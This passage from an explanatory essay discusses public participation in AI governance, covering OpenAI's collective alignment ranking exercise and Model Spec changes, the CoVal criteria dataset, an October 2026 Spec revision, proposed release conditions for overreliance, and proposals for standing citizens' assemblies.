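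Without reading the Spec, participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and the participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced its reading of the Spec, so the 80% agreement may partly reflect that training.

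OpenAI used both a researcher and a reasoning model to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. The researcher's method was slower and would be hard to use with many more people.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces the main change that OpenAI adopted, which mostly clarified an existing rule. The Spec already allowed general persuasive political content that did not exploit the characteristics of an individual or group. The new wording allowed such content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician, party or campaign.

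OpenAI did not adopt two more permissive requests. Many participants favoured political content tailored to particular audiences, but the company cited the risk of large-scale political targeting. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI said fitted its existing intentions but first needed more research and better safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) observes that people doing brief ranking exercises may not fully weigh such risks.

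The refusal on political content seems justified, and it shows a limit to adding up individual preferences. A person may find one tailored message useful, but fifty million of them could make an election worse for everyone. OpenAI had asked people to judge each answer in isolation, so the participants had no reason to consider this effect, which an assembly could have discussed.

The exercise was also poorly suited to finding neglected risks. OpenAI chose the prompts, concentrated on preferences that many participants shared, and did not ask participants to check the final proposals. It warned that it was least likely to adopt changes to its highest-level rules. Staff then reviewed the proposals. Under the process OpenAI described in March 2026, a broad group of employees approves the final text of the Spec. The public can comment on the text but cannot vote on it.

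*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned the same participants' views into something closer to a test. Participants had rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could write their own. After removing unusable entries, the researchers published the full set of 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, some of which conflict, and a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt. For a prompt about a manager who wants to avoid hiring women, the shorter version's criteria include warning about the legal risks and challenging sexist stereotypes.

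The researchers then asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so the scores are a weak guide to any one person's preferences. They are a fair guide to the group's preferences, matching its combined ranking on about 75% of pairs.

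Rare concerns can easily disappear from the short lists. Only the person who wrote a new criterion rated it, and the full scoring method gives more weight to criteria with more ratings. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants. A developer who trained a model only on the short lists would repeat the problem of the ten blind voters outvoted by 990 others. The full lists do keep the rare concerns on record.

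### The October 2026 revision

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". This is close to what the 2023 voters wanted when they put overreliance first. But the resemblance is weak evidence that the voters influenced the reorganisation, because OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, attributes the change to smarter models that take more consequential actions.

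The new guidance on agency consists of defaults, and users and developers can override most defaults. A student who tells the chatbot to skip the explanation may get just the answer. This respects the student's choice, but it also lets the people most inclined to rely on AI switch off the protection.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions of the spec and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. Difficult cases matter most for overreliance, because a model has to distinguish a tired accountant who wants a sum checked from a trainee who will never learn to do it alone if the model does it for them.

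*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck, and that it admits its models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec. In March the company had released Model Spec Evals, a small set of test scenarios chosen to cover as much of the Spec as possible. These could show whether a model follows the guidance on agency, but only a test with people could show whether people become less reliant on the model.

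### Release conditions and research money

*Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* criticises OpenAI's earlier experiments with public input as advisory, disconnected from release decisions and close to "market research". A release condition would answer this criticism directly. Overreliance is unlikely to meet the entry criteria of OpenAI's main framework, but a company could write a separate rule with a milder consequence than withholding the model.

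In the leaflet test, for example, a company could launch a model that added fewer than 20 percentage points of accepted errors. If the model added between 20 and 35, the company could launch it with medical advice disabled until the problem was fixed. If it added more, the launch would have to wait. Graduated consequences make it easier for a company to accept a rule about moderate harms, because a bad result would not always delay a launch.

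Companies might learn to pass the test without protecting anyone. They could add a warning that makes people check carefully during an hour in a laboratory but that regular users soon ignore. Outside evaluators should therefore keep the planted errors secret, change them for each model and repeat the test with experienced users. A careful company might also lose customers to a rival that skipped the test. If it lost many, only a law that covered both companies would keep the release condition in place.

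Concerns that nobody can yet measure need research money before they can become release conditions. François and colleagues include participatory methods and broader lists of harms among their five research priorities, and found few safety tests in languages other than English. A company or public funder could reserve a fixed share of its safety budget for concerns raised by the public. Specialists would first remove proposals that could not work, and a panel would then rank the rest, mostly by how much each harm matters.

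### Proposals for standing assemblies

An assembly that meets only once cannot check a year later whether a company kept its promises, or consider models built after it met. This is the main practical argument for a standing assembly with rotating members. It could compare each new result with the last and ask why a promised test had not appeared.

Supporters disagree about who should run such a body. In a 2023 Fortune article, Landemore, Tang and Andrew Sorota proposed that the United Nations commission a global process and leave its design to separate groups, including leaders in AI and in participatory democracy. Former members of citizens' assemblies would help govern it, with a balance between richer and poorer countries. In IAI's *We need to democratize AI*, Landemore and John Tasioulas draw on OpenAI's governance troubles to argue that holding powerful companies accountable is too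 important to leave to boards those companies appoint. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes several citizens' juries working in parallel to oversee advanced AI.

A reply to one of Landemore's essays, Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, suggests that the heads of AI companies may be best placed to run a global deliberation. Their chatbots could put the same question to hundreds of millions of people in a week. No lottery could reach as many people, and asking so many might reveal rare harms that a 90-person assembly would miss. But the company would write the question and its model would summarise the answers, so the rival governments that Landemore and Tang discuss would have little reason to believe the result.

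Most people would never serve on a standing assembly, so its claim to speak for them also needs defending. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* argues that such an assembly's legitimacy comes from a membership far more representative than an elected body's, and that the best processes use mass media to show everyone else how members reached their conclusions. But voters can't remove members chosen by lottery as they can elected politicians, which is a good reason to limit what a standing assembly may decide alone.

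*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers the Democracy Levels framework for judging how democratic such arrangements are. A modest start would be to give an assembly the power to add a concern to a company's list of required tests, and to demand a dated written reply whenever a model missed a threshold. Neither power would require members to judge technical evidence in a hurry. Companies could grant both powers by contract, but they have repeatedly rewritten their own safety rules since 2025, so powers set by law would be more secure.
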